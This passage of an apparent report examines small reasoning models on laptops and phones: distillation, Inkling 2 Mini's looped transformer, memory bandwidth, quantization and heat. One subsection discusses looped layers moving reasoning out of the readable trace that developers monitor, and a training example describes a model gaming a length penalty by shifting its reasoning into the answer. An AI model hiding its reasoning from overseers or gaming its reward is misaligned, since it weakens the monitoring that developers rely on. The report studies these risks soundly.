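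This makes it hard to start with a weak model, because it rarely gets difficult problems right. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model made no meaningful progress on the AIME, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model reached 22.3% after this training, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version without it.

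The fairest comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation started both from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME, while the distilled model scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led by 7 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on LiveCodeBench. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. This fits the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which models with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning.

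Reinforcement learning works better as a second stage, because a distilled student already gets enough problems right to learn from its successes. Soon after R1 appeared, Luo, Tan and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student to produce DeepScaleR-1.5B. They used about 40,000 competition problems that a program could grade. To save computing, they limited the length of the traces at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. The training took 3,800 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s and cost about $4,500. They estimate that copying DeepSeek's settings would have taken at least 70,000 chip-hours, even for a model this small.

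DeepScaleR's AIME score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, or about two more problems on a 15-problem exam. The new score is slightly above the 40.0% of o1-preview, an early version of o1. DeepScaleR's average over five tests rose from 48.9% to 57.0%, but all five were mathematics tests, and the training data included past problems from two of the same competitions. On Minerva Math, one of the other tests, the gain was under 4 points. o1-preview was a general-purpose model, so a small lead in competition mathematics is weak evidence of how the two compare overall.

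Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* describes a separate model for programming, trained from the same distilled starting point on about 24,000 programming problems with tests. At this size, reinforcement learning was a cheap way to produce specialized models, but it depended on problems with answers that a program could check. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in most other work.

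### Inkling 2 Mini

Small models have improved a great deal since then. On November 20, 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model for laptops. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion total parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active. It takes up about 20 GB of memory, so it fits on a MacBook Air with 32 GB but not on one with 16 GB or on a phone. In the company's demonstration, the model built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection.

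Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, reports that Thinking Machines shrank the model partly by removing two thirds of its experts during training. This saves a lot of memory but doesn't necessarily change the amount of arithmetic per token. If the lab changed nothing else, the model had at most about 79 billion parameters before the cut, three times its final number.

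Deleting experts also removes what they had learned. To make up for the loss, the lab retrained the model on 1 trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model, about 230 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its students. The retraining took around 3 × 10²² FLOP by the rule of thumb, counting the repeated layers described below. Distillation on this scale is closer to a second round of pre-training than to the short final stage used for DeepSeek's students.

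#### Running the middle layers three times

The model's most unusual feature is that it is a looped transformer. In a language model, each layer processes the output of the one before, and a token normally passes through every layer once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers in four blocks of six. It runs the first and last blocks once and the two middle blocks three times each, so each token goes through 6 + 18 + 18 + 6 = 48 layers.

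The device stores the repeated middle layers only once, so looping adds computation without increasing the memory needed for parameters. The model uses 3.4 billion parameter values per token, or 5.4 billion counting the repeats. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) compares the effect to having more parameters. Looping suits small hardware, although the chip may have to read the middle layers again on each pass.

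Constantin also reports the lab's comparison with an unlooped version. That version cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computing when running to match the looped one. If T is the computing for training the looped model and I is the computing for running it, the two designs come out equal when:

T + I = 0.925T + 2.4I, so I ≈ 0.05T

On these figures, looping saves more computing than it adds once running the model has used about a twentieth as much computing as training it did. A popular model would pass that point easily. The figures come from the lab's own tests of one design, and it isn't clear how well they would hold for other models.

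#### Independent scores

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model with five times as many active parameters, got the same score. The best model scored 58 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version of the index in October.

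Thinking Machines says that looping lets the model reach answers with fewer tokens. The model still averages about 152,000 tokens per task on the index, 38% more than the Qwen model, but each token takes less computing, so a task needs only around a third as much computing overall. At the developers' prices, a task costs $0.59 and takes 9 minutes, compared with $3.53 and 38 minutes for the Qwen model. GPT-6 Luna, a closed model that runs only in data centres, scores 28 and costs $0.15 per task. A laptop owner pays nothing per token, but someone who rents computing would get a better model for about a quarter of the price.

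#### Reasoning that leaves no text

Looping may make models harder to oversee. Developers can read a model's reasoning trace for signs that it is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. But the extra passes through the middle layers in a looped model produce no text, and Thinking Machines warns that the model can "reason longer without writing its reasoning down".

To measure this, the lab built a research version that can run with different numbers of loops. Without a written trace, the model could complete tasks that would take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. On a test of sequential reasoning, it kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training. With more loops, its written traces became shorter but stayed readable, and it did no worse on tests of sabotage during agent tasks.

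These results suggest that the problem is small so far. A 37-second task is short compared with work that fills 150,000 tokens, so most of the reasoning on hard problems still has to appear in the trace. The trend matters more, because the same change that makes a small model more capable also removes some of its reasoning from the trace. If the model's weights are open, there may be no developer reading the traces anyway.

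### Which abilities transfer

For mathematics and contest programming, the 2026 evidence for premise 2 is strong. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, trained general Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on collections of teacher traces, with phones in mind. The best results came from a collection of 1.2 million examples called OpenThoughts3:

| Test | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
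|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9% | 51% | 10% | 61% |
| AIME 2025 | 3% | 43% | 17% | 54% |
| LiveCodeBench | 23% | 50% | 36% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 31% | 40% | 37% | 47% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 72% | 36% | 80% | 56% |

The gain on science questions was much smaller than in mathematics, and scores on short Python tasks fell sharply. The 7B model also dropped from 83% to 58% on HumanEval, another set of simple programming tasks. Bondarenko and colleagues attributed the drops to the new models' habit of reasoning first, which conflicts with the immediate code these tests require. They also allowed only 1,024 tokens for each answer on these tests, compared with 32,768 on LiveCodeBench, so some answers may have reached the limit before they were finished. The lower scores may overstate how much programming ability the models lost, but they show that the training can make a small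 model worse at easy requests.

The researchers reduced this problem by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, that the device can switch on for hard questions. With an adapter that had about 4% as many trainable parameters as full training, the 7B model scored 56% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 61% it reached with full training. The 3B model scored only 18% with an adapter, compared with 51% with full training, so the method helps least on the smallest devices.

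#### Factual knowledge

Facts transfer less well than reasoning. A model can solve an algebra problem from a few general rules, but it can't work out an obscure date or name that it hasn't stored. Thinking Machines found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its total number of parameters. Extra loops improved the company's research model on tests with long documents but not on four tests of factual knowledge. Inkling 2 Mini reasons better than other models of its size, but its factual accuracy is similar to theirs.

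Larger models from the same company show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* compares the 276-billion-parameter Inkling Small with the original Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters according to the machine-learning researcher Raschka. The smaller model did slightly better on GPQA Diamond (89% against 87%) and on a set of very hard academic questions, but it did worse on factual knowledge and agent tasks.

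Search can make up for some of this. Inkling 2 Mini leads open-weight models of similar size on several tests that let a model look things up. Laptop users with an internet connection can benefit from this, but they lose some of the advantages of working offline.

#### Long agent tasks

It is harder to judge how well small models handle agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or web browser. A small early error can spoil the later steps. This should favour larger models, and the comparison of the first two Inkling models suggests that it does. But Thinking Machines says that Inkling 2 Mini does best on this kind of work. It completed 48.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, more than any other open-weight model under 100 billion parameters in the lab's comparison. The lab notes that test set-ups varied between models.

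Small models still lag well behind larger ones. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a model in the same family as Mini with 594 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, far too large for a laptop. It scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 20 for Mini. Agent tasks in coding and science make up at least 40% of that index, so Mini's lower score probably reflects weaker performance on those tasks as well as missing knowledge.

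Even so, agent ability seems to respond more to training than factual knowledge does. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Small with the earlier Inkling Small. The newer model scored 46% on a test of office automation, up from 5%, and 25% on FrontierCode 2.0, a demanding coding test, also up from 5%. Factual accuracy rose only from 32% to 34%, although the newer model had more than twice as many parameters. The gain was small partly because the newer model attempted 53% of the questions, compared with 77% for the earlier one.

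Premise 2 therefore holds for reasoning in a fairly narrow sense. Developers can give a small model much of a large model's skill at problems that contain the information needed to solve them, but they can't give it the large model's store of facts in the same way. Long agent tasks fall in between, and developers have made quick progress on them during 2026.

### The cost of the teacher

As with Minitron 4B, the low cost of these small models depends on someone else having paid for a large one. DeepScaleR's $4,500 covers only the last stage of a much longer process. DeepSeek estimates that R1's reinforcement learning and data preparation took 147,000 GPU-hours, worth $294,000. That excludes the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from, and of the Qwen and Llama models that were trained on R1's outputs. Whether the law should count the large model's compute toward the small model's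 total is a separate question.

The usual reply is that a developer pays for the teacher only once. DeepSeek made six students from R1, so the $294,000 comes to $49,000 per student. It also released R1 and the students under a licence that lets others build on them, and each further use spreads the original cost more thinly. Luo and colleagues' model and DeepCoder both started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, and Bondarenko and colleagues used a collection of 350,000 R1 traces. Developers also have other reasons to train large models, such as selling access to them, so the teacher may exist even if no one plans to distill it.

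The teacher doesn't have to be the largest model available. Bondarenko and colleagues trained students on reasoning traces from OpenThoughts3, which were generated by QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. These students did better than those trained on traces from R1, which is about 20 times larger. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B model reached 61% with the QwQ-32B traces and 37% with the R1 traces. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher, because OpenThoughts3 contains about nine times as many mathematics examples. But it shows that a mid-sized teacher can be good enough when it produces many examples.

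The reply works less well for new abilities. A developer pays for a teacher only once per level of ability, but students need a better teacher to keep up when the frontier advances. None of DeepSeek's students matched R1 on any of the four tests in the table when each wrote a single trace. Reinforcement learning after distillation could in principle take a student past its teacher, but DeepScaleR's 43.1% on the AIME was far below R1's 79.8%. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical, but that further advances may need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

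Running the teacher model can also take a lot of computing. A model with 17 billion active parameters, like Inkling 2 Small, would use about 2 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3.4 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens for a student. Retraining Inkling 2 Mini on that much text took roughly the same amount. Thinking Machines hasn't said how large the actual teacher was, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the teacher's work can double the computing needed for this kind of distillation.

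Outsiders also can't repeat the process with the same teacher, because the company keeps it private. They would need an open-weight teacher or paid access to a closed one, subject to any restrictions on distilling from US models. But Inkling 2 Mini's weights are free to download under a permissive licence, and people can run them without the teacher or the chips used in training.

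## What memory, bandwidth and power allow a small device to do

Anyone can download a small reasoning model, but its usefulness depends on how fast it runs on their device. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much memory the device has, how fast its chip can read that memory, and how much power the device can draw before it overheats or drains its battery. Long reasoning traces increase the demands on all three.

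### Memory bandwidth and writing speed

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time, so the chip can read a parameter from memory once and use it for all of them. It then writes the answer one token at a time, so the chip has to read all the active parameters again for each token. This sets a limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

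*EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) tested reasoning models on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded board with 64 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 16 GB, all of which the board must read from memory for each token it writes, so it can write at most 204.8 ÷ 16 = 12.8 tokens per second. The measured speed was about 10 tokens per second. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes. Processing a prompt is much faster than writing. The board processed 1,024 prompt tokens in 0.8 seconds but took 104.5 seconds to write the same number.

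Faster arithmetic would do little to speed up writing tokens. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the chip does about one operation for every byte it reads. Even the Orin's general-purpose cores could do about 26 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and its specialised units could do many more. Many phone and laptop chips include a neural processing unit (NPU), a section built for AI arithmetic. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference* (2026) compared NPUs with ordinary processors and found that neither was consistently faster at writing tokens.

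The rule gives these limits for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, which takes up 4 GB:

| Device | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second | Least time for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | about 100 GB/s | 25 | 6.7 minutes |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 102 GB/s | 26 | 6.5 minutes |
| MacBook Air, M5 chip | 153 GB/s | 38 | 4.4 minutes |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | about 1,800 GB/s | 450 | 22 seconds |
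| Nvidia B200 | about 8,000 GB/s | 2,000 | 5 seconds |

Real speeds are lower than the bandwidth allows. At 16 bits, the three models that Kubwimana and Huang tested ran at roughly 60 to 80% of their limits. At 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model generated 26 tokens per second on the Orin, about half its limit.

### The memory a long trace needs

The device also needs room for the KV cache. In each layer, the model stores a "key" and a "value" for every token so far. It matches each new token against the keys to find the relevant earlier text, and takes information from the corresponding values. The size of the cache is:

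bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 counts the key and the value, and the heads are separate lookups that run side by side in each layer. The 8-billion-parameter model in the Orin tests is DeepSeek's Llama student, which has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. With 2 bytes per number, a trace of 32,000 tokens needs:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 32,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁹ bytes, or 4.2 GB.

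The chip has to read this cache, along with the parameters, for every new token. At 16 bits per parameter, the total reaches 20.2 GB per token by the end of the trace, which lowers the Orin's limit from 12.8 to about 10 tokens per second. By the formula, the cache should add 3.3% to the data read for each token at a context of about 4,000 tokens, which is close to the 3.1% increase in time per token that Kubwimana and Huang measured.

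The cache matters more on a phone, because the parameters take only 4 GB at 4 bits each. A 4.2 GB cache therefore doubles both the memory needed and the data read per token. The 8.2 GB total would leave less than 4 GB of a 12 GB phone for the operating system and other apps. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number, as Bondarenko and colleagues do in their phone system, halves its size.

### What reasoning costs on a Jetson board

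Kubwimana and Huang compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with three ordinary models that answer directly, using MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge and reasoning. They also ran a sample of 150 questions to record time and energy.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time, sample | Energy, sample | Time, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, direct | 33.9% | 45 | 7.1 s | 210 J | 4.7 s |
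| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 58.3% | 64 | 2.5 s | 78 J | 6.6 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct | 60.9% | 40 | 0.6 s | 26 J | 4.3 s |
| 1.5B student, reasoning | 38.3% | 740 | 45.0 s | 404 J | 18.9 s |
| 8B student, reasoning | 61.7% | 811 | 143.3 s | 4,206 J | 87.2 s |
| 14B student, reasoning | 80.6% | 1,318 | 207.0 s | 2,599 J | 259.0 s |

The reasoning models spent 99.5 to 99.8% of their time generating tokens, the stage limited by memory bandwidth.

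Kubwimana and Huang write that reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were more than 7% more accurate than direct ones of similar size. In their tables, the advantage is large only over Gemma, a much weaker direct model. The 8B student, a reasoning model, scored 3.4 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B and less than one point higher than Qwen2.5 7B. Llama is the fairest comparison because it has the same design as the student. The student took 13 times as long as Llama on the full test.

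The time and energy figures are also uncertain. For the full test, the researchers calculated the times from a formula fitted to earlier measurements, because a complete run of the 14B model would have taken eight days. The formula came within 2% of measured times on 50 other questions, but the full-test times differ a lot from those in the 150-question sample. The 8B student took from 13 to more than 200 times as long as a direct answer, depending on which direct model and which set of times are used. The energy figure for the 14B student, 2,599 joules over 207 seconds, seems too low. It implies an average power of under 13 watts, but the same model drew 26.5 watts in a separate test of writing speed. At that power, each question would take about 5,500 joules.

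Reasoning helped the largest student more. The 14B model scored 80.6% in 259 seconds per question with reasoning, and 69.0% in 34 seconds when the researchers made it skip its trace. The 1.5B student did slightly better without its trace, at 41.0%. On a separate planning test, the 14B student got 12% of calendar problems and 19% of meeting problems right, while a Qwen model of the same size that answers directly got 32% and 27%. The student did better only at planning trips. These students learned mostly from mathematics and code, where reasoning training gives much larger gains, so slow answers on a small device are easier to justify for those tasks than for others.

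#### The cost comparison

Kubwimana and Huang, who work at NVIDIA, which makes the board, also argue that reasoning on such devices is far cheaper than in the cloud. They estimate that DeepScaleR-1.5B costs $0.30 per million tokens on the Orin, while OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview. Their estimate covers only electricity (2 cents) and wear on the hardware (28 cents), whereas OpenAI's price also has to cover research, staff and profit. o1-preview is also a general-purpose model, which DeepScaleR matches only in mathematics.

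The running cost also assumes that the board is never idle. The assumed rate of $0.045 an hour would recover the price of a $2,000 board after about five years of round-the-clock use. With one hour of use a day over the same period, the hardware cost per token would be 24 times as high, or nearly $7 per million tokens. That is still well below $60, but above the $4.40 OpenAI charged for o4-mini, a newer reasoning model the researchers also mention.

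### Shorter traces

Since time grows almost in proportion to the number of tokens, the simplest way to reduce it is to generate fewer. Cutting the trace off at 128 tokens lowered the 8B student's accuracy on MMLU-Redux from 61.7% to 37.9%, far below that of the direct Llama model. Asking for a short answer worked better with the larger students. When Kubwimana and Huang prompted the 14B student to answer in 256 words, it used 374 tokens instead of 1,318 and still scored 77.2%. The 1.5B student, prompted to answer in 128 words, generated 1,474 tokens, twice its usual number.

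Training can make short traces more reliable. Bondarenko and colleagues, who work for the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, note that a long trace can take several minutes on a phone. They gave their 7-billion-parameter model a second round of training by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

reward = correctness × length factor

Correctness is scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt sets a budget of between 1,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the length factor falls gradually from 1 to 0 across a range around that budget. If the range were 20% either side of a 4,000-token budget, a correct response would earn the full reward up to 3,200 tokens, half at 4,000 and nothing beyond 4,800. In early runs, the researchers penalised only the length of the trace, and the model learned to end its trace early and continue reasoning in the answer, which they fixed by counting every token.

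The new traces were 2.4 times shorter on average. In one example, a simple algebra problem, the original model found the answer quickly and then checked it several times, using 3,118 tokens in all. The retrained model used 810. At 20 tokens per second, that cuts the wait from 2.6 minutes to 40 seconds. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the researchers limited the length of the answer:

| Token limit | Before retraining | After retraining |
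|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 78% |
| 4,000 | 73% | 85% |
| 6,000 | 83% | 90% |
| 32,000 | 95% | 92% |

The method lowers accuracy by 3 points when there is plenty of time but raises it by much more than that when time is short, which suits a phone. However, these results measure tokens and accuracy, not seconds or energy on a phone.

#### Reasoning only when needed

Many requests don't need a reasoning trace, so Bondarenko and colleagues added a "switcher", a very small classifier that uses the model's internal representation of the prompt to decide whether to turn on the reasoning adapter. They trained it on about 2,000 questions, half easy, such as reading comprehension, and half hard, from mathematics, science and general reasoning.

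Turning on the adapter would normally mean processing the prompt again, because the KV cache from the plain model wouldn't match. Bondarenko and colleagues avoided this by switching the adapter off for the prompt during training, so it learned to work with the plain model's cache. On MATH-500, accuracy and average answer length both rose steadily as the switcher sent more questions to the adapter. The saving in daily use depends on how many requests are easy. The researchers assume the vast majority are, but they tested the switcher only on mathematics.

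### Several traces at once

The chip can generate several reasoning traces at once with little extra delay, because its arithmetic units are mostly idle when it generates only one. At each step, the chip reads each parameter once and uses it to compute the next token of every trace.

Hao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones*, built a system that does this on Qualcomm's phone chips. The chip's matrix unit works on blocks of 32 rows, and a single trace fills only one row. With eight traces, a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters was about as accurate on mathematics as a 3-billion-parameter model with one trace. The smaller model also used less energy, and the phone's total power stayed within 5 watts. The extra traces did add time, because the system did some of the work for each token on the ordinary processor. With 16 traces, that part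 took about half the time. Choosing the best answer also required a separate scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, and the reported time and energy figures cover only generating the traces.

Bondarenko and colleagues reduced that overhead by adding a small scoring layer to the model itself, which can reuse the existing KV cache. Without its reasoning adapter, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with one answer and 78.2% with a weighted vote among eight. A plain vote gave 77.5%, so most of the gain came from having more answers rather than from the scoring. With the adapter, a single long trace scored above 90%, much higher than voting among eight short answers without it.

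The Orin results show a similar limit. Writing 64 traces took only about twice as long as writing one. With a limit of 128 tokens per trace, using 32 traces raised accuracy by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but with 512 tokens per trace, the larger models stopped improving after four traces. Memory also limits the number of traces, since each needs its own KV cache. Eight traces of 32,000 tokens from the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 34 GB for the caches alone.

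Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units to speed up a single trace. A method that needs little compute predicts the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025) explains why the gains can be small on phones. The NPU takes about as long to check a few tokens as many, so short predictions waste most of its capacity, but the model rejects more of the tokens in long predictions.

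### Reading fewer parameters

Mixture-of-experts models ease the bandwidth limit more directly, because the chip reads only part of the model for each token. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 3 billion active parameters, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so a MacBook Air could write up to about 100 tokens per second with it. With a dense model of 35 billion parameters, the same laptop could write fewer than 9. The advantage shrinks when the device writes several traces at once, because each trace may need different experts, and the chip then has to read more of the model.

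The full model still takes up 17.5 GB, too much for a phone. One solution is to keep the experts in storage and load them into memory as the model needs them. *edge0* (2026) describes a program that runs this Qwen model with about 3 GB of active memory. The model has 40 layers with 256 experts each, and the experts in one layer take up about 310 MB at 4 bits. The program predicts which experts the model will need, so it can start loading them early.

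Storage is much slower than memory. *EDGEFLOW* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that a high-end phone took about 3 seconds to load an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits from storage, a rate of roughly 2.6 GB/s. If the phone had to load all of a dense model that size for every token, it would write one token every 3 seconds. Each expert in the Qwen model takes up about 1.2 MB. If the model used eight in each layer, it would need nearly 390 MB of experts per token, and a phone loading them all from storage could write about 7 tokens per second. It could write faster only if some of those experts were already in memory.

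#### Edge0's claims

Edge0 (2026), the company behind this program, says its version of the 35-billion-parameter model writes more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, using about 2.5 GB of memory. To reach that rate at the storage speed above, with eight experts per layer, the phone would need to have more than 80% of the required experts already in memory, although it could hold only a small part of the full set there. Faster storage or fewer experts per token would make this easier, but the claim needs an independent test.

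The company makes a larger claim for Edge0-145B, a model released on November 12, 2026, with 145 billion total parameters and about 10 billion active ones. Edge0 reports that it generates more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop such as a MacBook Pro and uses at most 29 GB of memory. The speed is plausible on an expensive machine. At 4 bits, the 10 billion active parameters take up 5 GB, so 80 tokens per second would need about 400 GB/s of memory bandwidth without the speculative decoding that the system also uses. The best MacBook Pro chip has 614 GB/s, but a MacBook Air has only 153 GB/s.

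The 29 GB figure for peak memory is harder to accept. Edge0 says that the most-used experts stay in the graphics processor's memory, about 40 GB of experts sit in system memory, and another 48 GB of vocabulary data stays in storage. Those 40 GB don't fit within a 29 GB peak, especially on a MacBook, where the graphics processor shares memory with the rest of the system. The 29 GB may count only part of what the model uses. KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) notes that Edge0 doesn't give the exact specifications of the laptop it tested and that most of the test scores come from the company itself. Edge0 has released the model and the software, so others can check its claims.

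Edge0 also gives a typical power draw of about 120 watts, three times what a MacBook Air's adapter supplies. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest found in laptops, would last 50 minutes.

#### Very large models at very low speed

Streaming can also make a model fit on a device that could never run it quickly. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes a program that runs a 1.5-terabyte model slowly with 25 GB of memory. As a hypothetical example, if a model needed 20 GB of experts from storage for each token and the drive read 5 GB/s, each token would take 4 seconds, and a trace of 10,000 tokens would take about 11 hours.

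That speed would be too slow for a useful assistant, but fast enough for someone who can wait overnight for a single dangerous answer. Limits on memory size and bandwidth therefore protect against misuse less than the speeds people expect in daily use would suggest.

### Heat and battery life

Phones have no fans, so they have to slow down when they get hot. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) had four devices write the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. Each device ran a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits.

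| Device | Peak tokens per second | Sustained tokens per second | Tokens written in 20 runs | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 16,380 | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 12,920 | 7% |
| Laptop with RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 35,780 | 12% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI chip | 6.9 | 6.9 | 11,280 | not applicable |

The iPhone began to slow by the third run and ended more than 40% below its peak speed. At the lower speed, a 10,000-token trace takes 7 minutes instead of 4. The Galaxy slowed less, but only because the researchers kept its screen off and chose settings that limited heat. In earlier runs without those settings, the phone cut its graphics processor to a minimum speed. The Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, never slowed and used less than 2 watts, but it would take 72 seconds to write a 500-token reply. The researchers tested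 one unit of each device, with different software on each, so the results don't show which hardware is better.

By these figures, a very small model uses about 3% of the iPhone's battery to generate a 10,000-token trace. Kubwimana and Huang found that a model with 14 billion parameters used seven times as much energy per token as one with 1.5 billion, so energy use grows almost in proportion to model size. A model with 7 billion parameters might use 10 to 15% of the iPhone's battery for one long trace.

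Other measurements suggest that heat becomes a problem well before the end of such a trace. *EnerInfer* (2026) ran the same size of model on a mobile device that was already warm, at 37 °C. At full speed, the model wrote 690 tokens in 40 seconds before the device reached its temperature limit. An energy-saving setting let it write 1,784 tokens in 165 seconds. *ThermE* (2026) found that one such chip's automatic slowdown starts only after the device has used most of its room for extra heat. Slowing down earlier and more gently can therefore produce more text overall. However, *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that a hot phone can use more energy in total because it runs slower and takes longer to finish.

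The slowdown can also last. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), an iPhone lost about half its speed during training, mostly within minutes, and didn't recover until the work stopped. Training is a heavier load than writing answers, but the result suggests that speeds measured in the first minute can overstate how fast a device will run on long tasks.

Premise 3 therefore holds fairly strongly for laptops and gaming cards, which can run capable small models at a usable speed for long periods when plugged in. Phones can handle short answers and an occasional trace of a few thousand tokens, but they are poorly suited to agents that reason for hours, even when the model fits in memory.

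### Serving many users at once

A data centre has faster memory than a personal device, but it also uses each read of that memory more efficiently. When many people use the same model, the chip can read the parameters once and write the next token for all of them. This is called batching. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, so the limit becomes:

total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ (parameter bytes + users × cache bytes per user)

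An Nvidia B200 running the 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, with 4,000 tokens of context, needs about 0.52 GB of cache per user. With one user, the chip reads 16.5 GB per step and can generate at most about 485 tokens per second. With 100 users, it reads 68 GB per step and can generate about 11,700 tokens per second in total, 24 times as many. Each user still gets about 117 tokens per second, much faster than anyone reads. Long traces reduce the advantage of serving many users at once, because the caches take up a growing share of the memory and bandwidth.

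Kubwimana and Huang measured the effect of batching on the Orin with DeepScaleR-1.5B. On the same hardware, generating about 196,000 tokens of answers took 4,358 seconds when the model wrote one answer at a time and 398 seconds when it wrote them in batches of 30, about 11 times faster. Energy use fell by about the same factor, and the estimated cost dropped from $0.30 to under $0.03 per million tokens.

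Someone using a laptop rarely has 30 separate requests at once. Parallel traces and teams of agents can supply more requests, but they only help with some tasks. A data centre can combine requests from thousands of people, including those who need only one answer. This probably helps explain why GPT-6 Luna costs less per task than Inkling 2 Mini on rented hardware, even though Luna is the better model.

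## Compressing model weights and the longer reasoning this can cause

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB, far more memory than a phone has and more than most laptops have. Quantization can shrink it to less than a tenth of that size. It also speeds up text generation, because the chip has fewer bytes to read for each token. But a compressed reasoning model often writes a longer reasoning trace, which can cancel out some or all of the time saved.

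### Rounding parameters to a few levels

Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. The device stores only the number of the level, plus a scale that a whole group of parameters shares:

level = round(parameter ÷ scale)

restored parameter = level × scale

Suppose the largest of a group of four parameters is 0.70. Four bits can represent 16 levels. If the levels from −7 to 7 are used, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1. With only three levels (−1, 0 and 1), the scale is 0.70 ÷ 1 = 0.7.

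| Original | Level at 4 bits | Restored | Level out of three | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 4 bits, rounding changes no parameter by more than 0.05. With three levels, the largest parameter sets the scale and the other three round to zero. A smaller scale would spread the error more evenly but couldn't remove it.

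Real groups are larger, often 128 parameters. A 16-bit scale for each group adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per parameter. Storing one of three levels takes log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which makes 1.71 with the scale. With two levels, −1 and +1, the total is 1.125 bits. For 27 billion parameters, the memory needed is:

| Bits per parameter | Calculated size | Size of a published version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | 54 GB |
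| 4 | 13.5 GB | 17.6 GB |
| 1.71 | 5.8 GB | 5.9 GB in theory, 7.2 GB in use |
| 1.125 | 3.8 GB | 3.9 GB |

The published sizes come from PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, the technical page for one of the compressed models described below. Some labels understate the average number of bits per parameter. The "4-bit" version in the table averages 5.2, and a popular "2-bit" version of the same model averages 2.8. The three-level version takes 7.2 GB in use because current software stores each parameter in 2 full bits.

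### Rounding after training or during it

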